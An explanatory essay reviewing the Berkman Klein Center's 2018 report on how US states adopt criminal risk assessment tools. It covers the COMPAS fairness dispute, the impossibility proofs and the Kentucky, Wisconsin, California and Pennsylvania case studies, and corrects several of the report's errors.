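# "Assessing the Assessments": Christopher Bavitz and coauthors on how US states adopt criminal risk assessment tools

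## What is the report, and what dispute did it enter?

*Assessing the Assessments* is a report on how American states choose and use risk assessment tools, the statistical instruments that score how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society published it on 14 December 2018. Christopher Bavitz, who teaches at Harvard Law School, wrote it with Sam Bookman, Jonathan Eubank, Kira Hessekiel and Vivek Krishnamurthy. They wrote for state and local officials, especially those who have to find and buy a tool once a legislature has decided that the courts should have one. They point out that many of these buyers are generalists whose other contracts cover "everything from stationery to uniforms".

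"Assessing the Assessments" is a desk study based on statutes, a court ruling, the papers of state commissions, public testimony, academic articles and journalism. Bavitz and his coauthors collected no new data and did not survey the contracts that states sign with vendors, so the quality of their case studies depends on what others had already found. They draw lessons from the four cases, and then four questions for a buyer to ask, about accuracy, fairness, interpretability and ease of use. They neither endorse nor reject the tools in principle.

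Two of the states, Kentucky and California, used or considered the tools for pretrial decisions about whether an arrested person goes home, pays bail or stays in jail until the case ends. In Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the tools were for sentencing. Bavitz and his coauthors blur this distinction a little when their introduction describes officials "selecting the right pretrial risk assessment tool", which fits only half of their cases. The distinction matters because a pretrial judge needs to know about the next few months for someone no court has convicted, while a sentencing judge is dealing with a convicted person and may be looking years ahead.

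### From a defendant's file to a risk label

Developers build a risk assessment tool by finding facts in past defendants' records that are associated with later arrests or missed hearings, and giving each fact a weight. An officer then enters the same facts about a new defendant, and the software combines them into a score. The score describes how people with similar files behaved, but it cannot be used to identify which of them will reoffend.

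The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of the Michigan company Northpointe. Its core scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that started the dispute described below. The inputs include education and employment but not race. Northpointe has described some of the components but keeps the specific calculations secret. Its violence scale, for instance, is a weighted combination of a person's current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with work or schooling.

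The result is a score from 1 to 10, which COMPAS labels "low" risk (1 to 4), "medium" (5 to 7) or "high" (8 to 10). Someone has to decide how much risk justifies each label, and statistics can't settle that. A defendant who scores 5 is labeled "medium" but would be "low" if the cutoff were one point higher.

People who wanted fewer defendants in jail supported risk assessment tools mostly because the tools would replace money bail. Under money bail, a judge sets a sum and defendants stay in jail unless they can pay it, regardless of the danger they pose. In 2017 a workgroup of California's judiciary called that system "unsafe and unfair" because it ties liberty to money and not to the likelihood of future crime, according to the Rosenberg Foundation's *Chief Justice Workgroup*. MassINC (2015), a Massachusetts research group, reported that the median bail for African-American defendants was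 four times the median for white defendants in Barnstable County and five times in Berkshire County. It hoped that a validated tool, meaning one whose predictions have been tested against what defendants later did, would save money and reduce racial bias. Even after reformers agreed that cash bail should end, judges still needed some way to decide whom to hold, and The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained* notes that the solution was often an algorithm.

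### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, tested COMPAS on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used the scores in pretrial release decisions. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's method. The reporters used a public-records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth (a check of 400 random cases found matching errors in 3.75%). They counted a person as a reoffender if that person was arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. To calculate error rates, they dropped everyone with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people, and counted both "medium" and "high" scores as higher risk.

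COMPAS had put 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) in the higher-risk group, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). These percentages are the tool's false positive rates for each group. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of black reoffenders.

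Bavitz and colleagues give the false positive rates as 42% and 22%, and present them as ProPublica's key finding. The numbers are sound, but they come from a reanalysis of the same Florida data by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, published in the Washington Post. The report's own footnote points to that article. The difference from ProPublica's own figures almost certainly comes from the choice of sample. ProPublica had a second, smaller file for its regressions, limited to 6,172 people whose score it could tie to a particular criminal case. Of these, 5,278 were black or white defendants, which fits the "about 5,000" that Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe. Another team also got 42% and 22% using exactly those 5,278 people.

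Bavitz and colleagues make a second, slightly more serious mistake when they write that the two-to-one gap appeared with all other variables held constant. The error rates come from raw counts, with no controls. ProPublica did run a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, but it gave a different and smaller result, with black defendants 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

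Northpointe, called equivant since 2017, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had used the wrong statistics, and that by the right ones the scales are equally accurate for black and white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, the other team to study the 5,278 defendants, made a fuller case in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from September 2016. They tested for bias the way psychologists test an exam, by checking whether a given score went with the same outcome in both groups. It largely did. Of those whom COMPAS rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were rearrested; the figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. The team also compared the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. It was 0.69 for white defendants and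 0.70 for black defendants, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Some of their objections to ProPublica are stronger than others. They were right that the reporters relied on a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0578), in a sample of more than 10,000, where even trivial differences tend to pass it. They also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on pretrial defendants, when Northpointe had built them for people on probation or parole. That is a fair point about COMPAS, but it is at least as much a criticism of Broward County, which was using the scales on pretrial defendants, as of the journalists who examined that use. Finally, they objected to grouping "medium" scores with "high" ones. When they counted only "high" scores as risky, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Fewer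 people were wrongly classed as risky, but the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from about two to one to nearly three to one.

Flores and colleagues said explicitly that they were not endorsing risk assessment at sentencing, the subject of half of the Berkman Klein case studies. They worried that a flawed exposé would discourage policymakers from using tools that, by their reading of decades of research, predict better than professional judgment alone.

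*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data. The two-year file contained too many reoffenders, and correcting the cutoff date lowered the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's central finding stands. It does change the share of flagged people who reoffend, the statistic Northpointe preferred.

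### Why both sides could be right

By the autumn of 2016, the two camps mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which one measures fairness. Under Northpointe's test, a tool is fair if black and white defendants with the same score reoffend equally often. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that, at a score of seven, 61% of black and 60% of white defendants reoffended. Under ProPublica's test, a tool is fair if, among people who never reoffended, it flagged both groups equally often. Both tests seem reasonable, but two proofs showed that no tool can pass both except in special cases.

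In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three conditions for a fair tool. If the tool gives a set of people a 60% risk, about 60% of them should reoffend, and this should hold within each group. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. The paper proves that all three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge estimating risk by instinct as well as to software.

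Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for tools that sort people into two bins, and the reasoning fits into one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR (false positive rate) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The equation follows from these definitions. The number of reoffenders multiplied by 1 − FNR is the number the tool caught. For each of those, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people whom it flagged wrongly. Dividing the total number of wrongly flagged people by the number of non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different p, their false positive rates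 have to differ.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. The tool works equally well on both groups in that it flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone whom the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
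| Non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A member of group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as a member of group B who does not reoffend, even though nobody designed the tool to favor either group. The developers could raise the threshold for group A until its false positive rate also fell to 17%. But if a flag still meant a 60% chance of reoffending, the tool would catch only about 26% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group B's, so the unfairness would shift from the false positive rate to the share of reoffenders caught.

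Differing reoffending rates explain only part of the gap ProPublica found. The proofs show that some gap is unavoidable when these rates differ, but they don't determine its size. With ProPublica's own counts in Chouldechova's equation, the difference in reoffending rates (51% of black and 39% of white defendants) would by itself make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the remaining difference arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which depends partly on where the cutoff is set.

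The reoffending rates are also open to question because they are based on arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned that police may arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct. If so, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the danger that black defendants pose. They added that outsiders could not fully assess how unfair COMPAS might be because its formula was secret.

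How much the gap matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova worked through a simple policy in which flagged people get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Under that policy, the difference in average penalty between two groups' non-reoffenders equals the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If, in the example, a flag means thirty days in jail and no flag means none, non-reoffenders would spend an average of twelve days in jail in group A and about five in group B. If a flag led to drug treatment or help with housing instead, the people wrongly flagged would get extra help. So a state needs to decide what the score is for before it can judge whether the tool is fair.

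### The Massachusetts letters

A year before the report came out, two of its authors had taken these arguments to the Massachusetts legislature. In October 2017 the state Senate passed Senate Bill 2185, *An Act relative to criminal justice reform* (2017). One section directed the state's pretrial services to "create or choose a risk assessment tool" to help judges decide whether to release or detain defendants, subject to funding, and to test it within the state for economic, racial, gender or other bias. Senators also adopted an amendment that made information about the tool, its data and any audits a public record.

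On 9 November eleven researchers from Harvard and MIT responded with *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (2017), by Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues. The signatories included Hessekiel, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. They accepted that the tools might have a place and might in some cases do better than existing practice, but they objected that the state was about to mandate a tool and work out the details later. They wanted five areas studied first.

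- Bias. The bill spent one sentence on it. The signatories wanted explicit fairness criteria, and rules for proxy variables, which are inputs such as housing status that correlate with race or class and can stand in for them.
- Validation. They asked for checks in each jurisdiction against what defendants actually did, for regular tests of error rates by race and gender, and for outside oversight, possibly by a standing commission.
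- Use in court. Judges and lawyers would need continual training, and a consistent framework for acting on a score. The labels, the signatories stressed, are "a matter of policy, not math".
- Kinds of risk. Someone who may miss court because of mental illness is a different case from someone who may commit a violent crime while awaiting trial, and most pretrial tools did not separate such risks adequately.
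- Building or buying. The state should consider developing its own tool, and set firm conditions for any vendor if it bought one.

They compared the last of these to the problems with voting machines. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, local governments rushed to buy electronic voting systems. Nearly twenty years later, many were stuck in poor contracts with a handful of vendors, some of whom invoked intellectual property to obstruct audits, and the money already spent made it hard to leave. The parallel with a secret scoring formula is close, and it may be the letter's most practical point, since a contract can outlast the officials who signed it. But the argument is by analogy, and the signatories did not cite a court system trapped in this way by a risk assessment vendor.

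The House passed its own reform bill, which also had provisions on risk assessment, and a conference committee began reconciling the two bills. In February 2018 most of the same group wrote to legislators again (Cyberlaw Clinic, *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators re*, 2018). In *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues argued more bluntly than before that the right approach was "not a mandate in favor of adoption". They wrote that the technology was changing fast, that few people understood its consequences, and that inertia might make a tool hard to drop once courts had adopted it.

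The legislature passed a law in 2018, Chapter 69, that set up a special commission to evaluate the bail system and recommend changes. This is close to what the researchers had asked for, but it doesn't prove that their letters led to it. State Senator Cindy Friedman, who co-chaired the commission, lists its more modest proposals in *Massachusetts bail reform commission issues final report*, including text messages to remind defendants of court dates.

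Criticism of the tools grew stronger while the commission was meeting. Civil-rights groups including the ACLU and the NAACP had signed a joint statement of concern in 2018, according to *The Biased Algorithm* (2019). In July 2019, twenty-seven researchers declared that pretrial tools suffer from "serious technical flaws" and objected to using them to reduce jail populations, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical flaws pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns* (2019). Their position went further than either Massachusetts letter. One of the researchers, Jonathan Zittrain, was a director of the center and had signed both letters.

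The commission delivered its *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019) on 31 December 2019. It did not recommend risk assessment tools for bail decisions, citing a high risk of racial bias. It also recommended keeping cash bail, at least for the time being, according to WGBH's *State commission recommends keeping cash bail in Massachusetts at least for now* (2020). The share of defendants whom district court judges held on bail had fallen from 7.8% to 6.9% after a ruling by the state's highest court.

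## What happened in the four states it studied?

While Massachusetts legislators could still debate whether to adopt a risk assessment tool, judges in Kentucky, Wisconsin and parts of California were already using risk scores, and Pennsylvania had spent most of a decade building its own tool. Bavitz and colleagues drew their lessons from these last four states. They are mostly right about what went wrong there, but less reliable on dates and legal details.

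### Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 463, a criminal justice law meant to curb the cost of jails and prisons. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and judges already had access to the 2011 version of the tool when the law took effect that June. Bavitz and colleagues get this order wrong when they write that the law required release for low-risk defendants and that the state adopted a tool to carry this out. The law newly required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason. Albright (2025) writes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a few words to a court officer over the phone, such as "flight risk", were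 enough.

The tool was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, having no settled local address added two, and a past felony conviction added one. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, and judges heard only the risk level. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate. Before the law, judges had waived money bail in only about a third of cases, so the legislature was asking them to change their practice greatly.

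In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions before and after the law. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, The Intercept (2020) reported, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The share of people who left jail rose by less, because some of those spared money bail would have been able to pay it. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also increased.

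Bavitz and colleagues worked from a 2017 draft of this study, and their case study does not mention that the effect on release was small and faded. They concentrate on race and say that Stevenson "detected concerning racially discriminatory effects", which overstates the finding. Black and white defendants benefited about equally within each county, but white defendants gained more statewide because judges in mostly white counties changed their habits more.

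Both can be true. Suppose that judges in a mostly white county release an extra 20% of defendants of each race, and judges in a mixed county release an extra 5% of each.

| | Mostly white county | Mixed county | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Extra white defendants released | 180 | 25 | 205 (14.6%) |
| Extra black defendants released | 20 | 25 | 45 (7.5%) |

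Neither county favors either race, but white defendants gain almost twice as much because most of them live in the county where the judges responded. Testing the tool for bias would not have revealed the problem. Bavitz and colleagues explain this mechanism correctly after their misleading opening, and the best lesson in their Kentucky case is that a state can adopt an unbiased tool and still widen a racial gap.

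Stevenson's comparison has a weakness because House Bill 463 made other changes at the same time, such as directing police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, excluded those offenses and studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. Relative to them, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%.

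Part of that rise may have come from judges looking at the risk levels for the first time. So Albright also compared cases that scored 13, the top of the moderate range, with cases that scored 14. Their predicted risk is almost identical, but only the 13s came with a recommendation to waive money bail. The gap between the two groups was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it. Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 points to the recommendation itself, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the levels. That is an increase of 30% to 40% on a base of 16%.

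Albright argues that the advice mattered so much, even though the prediction had not changed, because it gave judges political cover. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a visible mistake, while nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. A recommendation from the legislature lets the judge share the blame. This is an inference, since the court records don't include motives, but one result supports it well. Judges also became about 15 points more lenient toward people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, and they can't have learned much about those defendants from a "low risk" label.

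An earlier draft by Albright also examined race, which the main text of the 2025 version does not. Before the law, black and white defendants at low or moderate risk avoided money bail at similar rates. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. Three-quarters of that difference disappeared once Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Where the black share of a judge's defendants was 10 points higher, the judge's response was about 4 points weaker. This closely matches Stevenson's finding, though neither study establishes why those judges responded less strongly.

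The Kentucky evidence also weakens one lesson that Bavitz and colleagues draw from it, that states should give judges explicit guidance on how to use a score. Kentucky had put such guidance in a statute, and it worked until judges gradually stopped following it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

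Kentucky eventually responded by taking some decisions away from judges. At the start of 2017, it made release without money bail mandatory for low- and moderate-risk people charged with low-level crimes. Kentucky Pretrial Services now uses the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed with funding from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Its staff can release low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors without bringing them before a judge, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page. For everyone else, the score is still only advice to the judge.

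Albright (2022) estimated that automatic release cut time in pretrial detention by more than 25 person-years annually, with no detectable effect on rearrests, but that people missed about 364 more court dates a year. The policy is worthwhile if one missed court date does less harm than 26 days in jail, which seems very likely for a minor charge. Bavitz and colleagues hoped that automatic release would also narrow the differences between counties. It should, for the cases it covers, but it wouldn't remove the racial gap entirely. Albright's earlier draft calculates that if every judge had always followed the 2011 recommendation, black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail, because their average scores were higher. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

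Other states may find it hard to copy this. Bavitz and colleagues credit Kentucky's pretrial office with collecting the data that revealed the problem and with adjusting the rules afterward. But Kentucky is "one of very few states" with a statewide pretrial service, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026). Where each county keeps its own records, nobody may notice that judges have returned to their earlier practices.

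### Wisconsin

In Wisconsin, judges introduced the tools. A court program called "Assess, Inform, Measure" began in 2006 in eight of the state's 72 counties. Staff scored convicted defendants and gave the results to the sentencing judge in a presentence report. The aim was to find low-risk people who could safely be given a milder sentence than prison. Each county chose its own tool. Some, including La Crosse County, picked COMPAS, while several others picked a rival product, the LSI-R.

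No statute authorized using COMPAS in sentencing. In 2009 the legislature required risk assessment only for deciding which convicted people should get which community services, and the Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS the next year. The vendor had designed the tool for a similar purpose, not for sentencing.

The case of Eric Loomis, a defendant from La Crosse County, forced a decision on the issue. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Bavitz and colleagues write that the sentence was for "involvement in a drive-by shooting", which blurs the difference between the accusation and his convictions. The judge mentioned Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

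Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure, in three ways: the secret formula made it impossible to check whether the sentence rested on accurate information, a score built from other people's records denied Loomis an individual sentence, and COMPAS took gender into account. Secrecy was itself a ground of the appeal, though Bavitz and colleagues treat it as a complication and present only the other two points as the claim. It is also the ground that matters most to an official about to sign a contract with a vendor.

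The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that the score had not decided the sentence, because the judge had other reasons for it. But it ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must explain what else supports the sentence. They may use it to set the terms of supervision, to judge whether someone can live safely in the community, and to divert low-risk people from prison. It's hard to see how a judge could follow all of these rules, because diverting someone from prison for a low score is a decision about whether to imprison that person, and a defendant whose score is too high for diversion goes to prison.

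The court also required every presentence report that contains COMPAS scores to carry a written warning with five parts:

- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately.
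- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- The developer built COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, called the ruling one of the most sophisticated by any court on these tools, but doubted that trial judges would heed it. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) was harsher, objecting that the warning doesn't convey how strong the criticisms are, that judges lack the information to act on it, and that the court overlooked the pressures on judges to use the scores anyway. These objections seem right. A judge who is told that a score may be biased, but not by how much or in which cases, can't correct for the bias, and the warning is the same for every defendant. The fourth part of the warning is the most damaging to the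 state, since Wisconsin could have ordered validation at any time in the previous decade.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stood. Bavitz and colleagues ask why a tool was in "widespread use for 10 years" before anyone set formal safeguards. The question is fair, but the description exaggerates how widely the tool was used, because the program started in eight counties and several of those used a different product.

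A more serious problem is the statement in "Assessing the Assessments" that Wisconsin signed non-disclosure agreements with tool developers. The footnote cites only a New Mexico agreement, between the Arnold Foundation and officials in Bernalillo County, and the Wisconsin case study doesn't mention such a contract either. The case does establish that neither Loomis nor the court could see the formula, but a vendor can arrange that by never handing it over. Wisconsin may have signed something, but the report doesn't support the claim, so readers have no good basis for repeating it. This matters because a state needs to renegotiate if it has promised secrecy, but needs to ask for the formula if it never received it.

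### California

California had no statewide tool. State law required each of the 58 county courts to write its own schedule of bail amounts, and counties could also choose their own risk assessment tools. By 2017 they were using nearly a dozen different ones, including COMPAS.

In Santa Cruz County in 2015, according to Human Rights Watch, judges agreed with 84% of the tool's recommendations to detain but only 47% of its recommendations to release. If the tool had recommended releasing 60 of 100 defendants, judges who agreed at those rates would have released only about 35. When judges mostly override recommendations to release, a tool meant to reduce jail populations serves mainly to support detention. The pattern fits Albright's account of how judges weigh mistakes, but these figures cover one county in one year, and the judges may have known things about the defendants that the tool did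 not use.

The judiciary's 2017 workgroup wanted the legislature to replace money bail with a validated tool. It asked for public disclosure of both the factors and the algorithm, which would have ruled out products with secret algorithms, such as COMPAS. It also wanted separate tools for domestic violence and sexual assault cases, and said that a tool must not show "any implicit or explicit bias". Bavitz and colleagues correctly reply that this last requirement means little until someone says how to measure bias and against what baseline, and that policymakers should make that choice instead of leaving it to statisticians. The proofs by Kleinberg and Chouldechova strengthen this point because they mean no vendor could satisfy the requirement as written.

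This case study was already out of date when it was published. Bavitz and colleagues describe Senate Bill 10 as a "recently-introduced" proposal, and praise it for excluding education, employment and housing status from pretrial tools and for requiring regular validation. A footnote shows they last looked at the bill in March 2018. That August, legislators rewrote it heavily and Governor Jerry Brown signed it, more than three months before the report came out. The law would have ended cash bail and made risk assessment the basis for deciding who stays in jail.

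The California law never took effect. Bail companies gathered enough signatures to put it to a referendum, Proposition 25, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected it. The companies were defending their business, but Human Rights Watch, the source of the Santa Cruz figures, also opposed the law. It objected to algorithms deciding who goes free and to the power that judges would have kept to detain people. So we can't tell from the vote whether Californians preferred cash bail or distrusted its replacement. The result left money bail and the county tools in place. A separate 2019 law, Senate Bill 36, set validation and reporting rules for those tools.

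### Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania avoided secret formulas by building its own tool. In 2010 its legislature told the state's sentencing commission to develop a tool to help judges choose sentences, with the goal of sending fewer people to prison. The commission was due to vote on the tool in June 2018, but local opposition and a motion from state representative Joanna McClinton delayed the vote until December.

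Some opponents objected because the instrument used only static factors, such as gender, age and past convictions, which defendants cannot change. It gave everyone under 25 the same weight for age, counted juvenile convictions however old they were, and gave no credit for completing a treatment program. This is a strong objection to a sentencing tool, since a sentence is supposed to respond to the person being sentenced. But the obvious factors that a person can change are employment, education and housing, which the early version of California's bill would have banned as stand-ins for race and class. A developer who tried to satisfy both sets of objections would have few factors left to use.

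The other objection was about race. The instrument did not use race as a factor, and the commission reported that it underpredicted reoffending by African-American offenders, meaning that they reoffended somewhat more often than their scores implied. By the test that Northpointe favored for COMPAS, the instrument was lenient toward them. But the critics were concerned with where the records came from. The Barristers' Association of Philadelphia, a group of African-American lawyers, said that relying on data produced by racial profiling "bakes the discrimination in the cake". Corbett-Davies and colleagues had given a similar warning about arrests in Florida. Here the warning applies to convictions, both the past ones that go into the score and the later ones used to test it.

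Bavitz and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to poor communication. The commission had planned to use arrest data, which would have widened racial disparities, and then went back to convictions, but some of the groups that testified in June 2018 had evidently not heard about the change. They also report that so few people attended the early public hearings that the commission had to extend its deadline for comments. For this they cite a FiveThirtyEight article, which they date to August 2018, two months after they say they last read it. It was actually published in August 2015. The correct date makes the events easier to understand, because it shows that few people came while the instrument was a technical project and that the opposition appeared three years later, when a vote was near. Better publicity in 2018 would have come too late to influence the design, and it would not have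 answered the objection about policing.

The report describes the instrument as having "failed to get off the ground". It took effect on 1 July 2020, but in a narrower role. It identifies cases in which a judge may want more information, such as a full presentence report, rather than helping to set the sentence. Published accounts disagree about whether the judge sees the risk label or only the suggestion to seek more information. The governing text is chapter 305 of title 204 of the Pennsylvania Code.

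Judges in Pennsylvania seem to have made little use of the instrument. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials there for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, which some called useless. Her evidence is a small set of interviews, not a count of cases. Pruss attributes the lack of use to how the courts worked rather than to fear of algorithms. Counties already had their own customs about when to order a presentence report, judges were poorly informed about the instrument, and the commission's concessions to its critics had left the tool providing little information. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary also emphasizes the role of the courts' workings.

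## What does the report tell governments to ask before adopting a tool?

In Kentucky and Wisconsin, the hardest questions about risk scores came up only after judges had begun using them. Bavitz and colleagues want officials to ask those questions earlier, even though the generalists who buy the tools usually can't check a vendor's statistics and may never see the scoring formula. The report recommends steps for each stage of adoption and four questions to ask about any tool.

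### Steps for each stage

Before a state builds or buys a tool, it should decide which kinds of information the tool may use, and exclude inputs that could stand in for race or class. Karp (2023), who reviewed the questionnaires and scoresheets of existing tools, would also exclude questions about a defendant's attitudes and associates. According to Karp, these correlate only weakly with reoffending, and including them has lowered the tools' accuracy. If that's right, a state could drop them without making its tool less accurate.

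Once courts start using the scores, Bavitz and colleagues want a statute or court rule on how judges should weigh them, and repeated training so that judges interpret them consistently. The state should publish the tool's inputs and algorithm, along with measures of its accuracy and bias. It should refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements and use its purchasing power to make vendors more transparent. Contracts should allow for changes, because the first attempt will need some.

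Bavitz and his coauthors also want outside researchers and journalists to help test the tools, and call these outsiders a "neutral" resource. The COMPAS dispute casts doubt on that neutrality, but it also provides a better argument for involving outsiders. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the surplus of reoffenders in ProPublica's data when they reanalyzed it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* could expose it three years later only because the journalists had published their files.

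None of the four case studies follows a contract after the purchase, but the California State Auditor's *Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation* (2011) describes what happened in that state's prisons. The prison system acquired COMPAS in 2005 under an arrangement that let state agencies buy software at preset prices, and in 2010 it signed a $3.97 million contract to extend COMPAS to more prisons. Only Northpointe could modify the software. Nobody had tested the reoffending score on Californian offenders, so the department built its own score and then agreed with Northpointe to add it to COMPAS. The department had issued no regulations on using the results and had not trained the staff who made the final decision on where to send each prisoner.

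The auditor recommended suspending COMPAS until the department had written rules and a plan to measure whether the tool reduced reoffending. The department disagreed, partly because it would lose five years of training. The Massachusetts letters had warned of a similar problem in their comparison to voting machines, although here the investment in staff, more than any clause in the contract, made the tool hard to abandon.

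### Why not use an existing impact assessment?

Governments and companies already have procedures for anticipating the harm a project might do. Bavitz and colleagues considered three of them.

Companies carry out human rights impact assessments under principles that the United Nations adopted in 2011. An official could organize one around the rights that a risk score affects, such as liberty, a fair hearing and freedom from discrimination. But companies mostly use these assessments for projects such as mines, where past experience makes the effects on people's homes, income and water fairly predictable. A tool's effect on different racial groups appears only over time, so a single assessment before the purchase could miss it. Human rights are also minimum standards, so two tools might both pass and leave the buyer no way to choose between them. The four questions have the same timing problem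 if a buyer asks them only once.

European law requires organizations to carry out a data protection impact assessment for some uses of personal information. They must describe how they will use the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and plan safeguards. Bavitz and his coauthors like that this makes agencies stop and think, but the assessment doesn't address the particular problems of algorithms in criminal courts.

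The closest model was the algorithmic impact assessment that the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, proposed in April 2018. It would inform the public about a government's algorithms, let outside researchers audit them, build agencies' own expertise, and give people a chance to object. The procedure covers government as a whole and doesn't specify what makes one risk tool better than another. The four questions are meant to fill that gap, so they complement AI Now's proposal.

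### Accuracy

A government should ask for validation studies by people independent of the developer, and check whether results from elsewhere are likely to hold locally. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 tools, which found that researchers had tested the validity of most of them in only one or two American studies, and had often developed the tool themselves. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues still described the extent and quality of the evidence as uncertain.

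Bavitz and colleagues say that California's prison department found COMPAS lacked predictive accuracy there, but the California State Auditor reported that nobody had tested it on the state's offenders. A buyer should be wary in either case, though an untested tool might still work. The test also has to match the tool's intended use. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* used a New Mexico jail's records to check how well the scores predicted misconduct in custody. Even a good result would be weak evidence that the scores also predict arrests after release.

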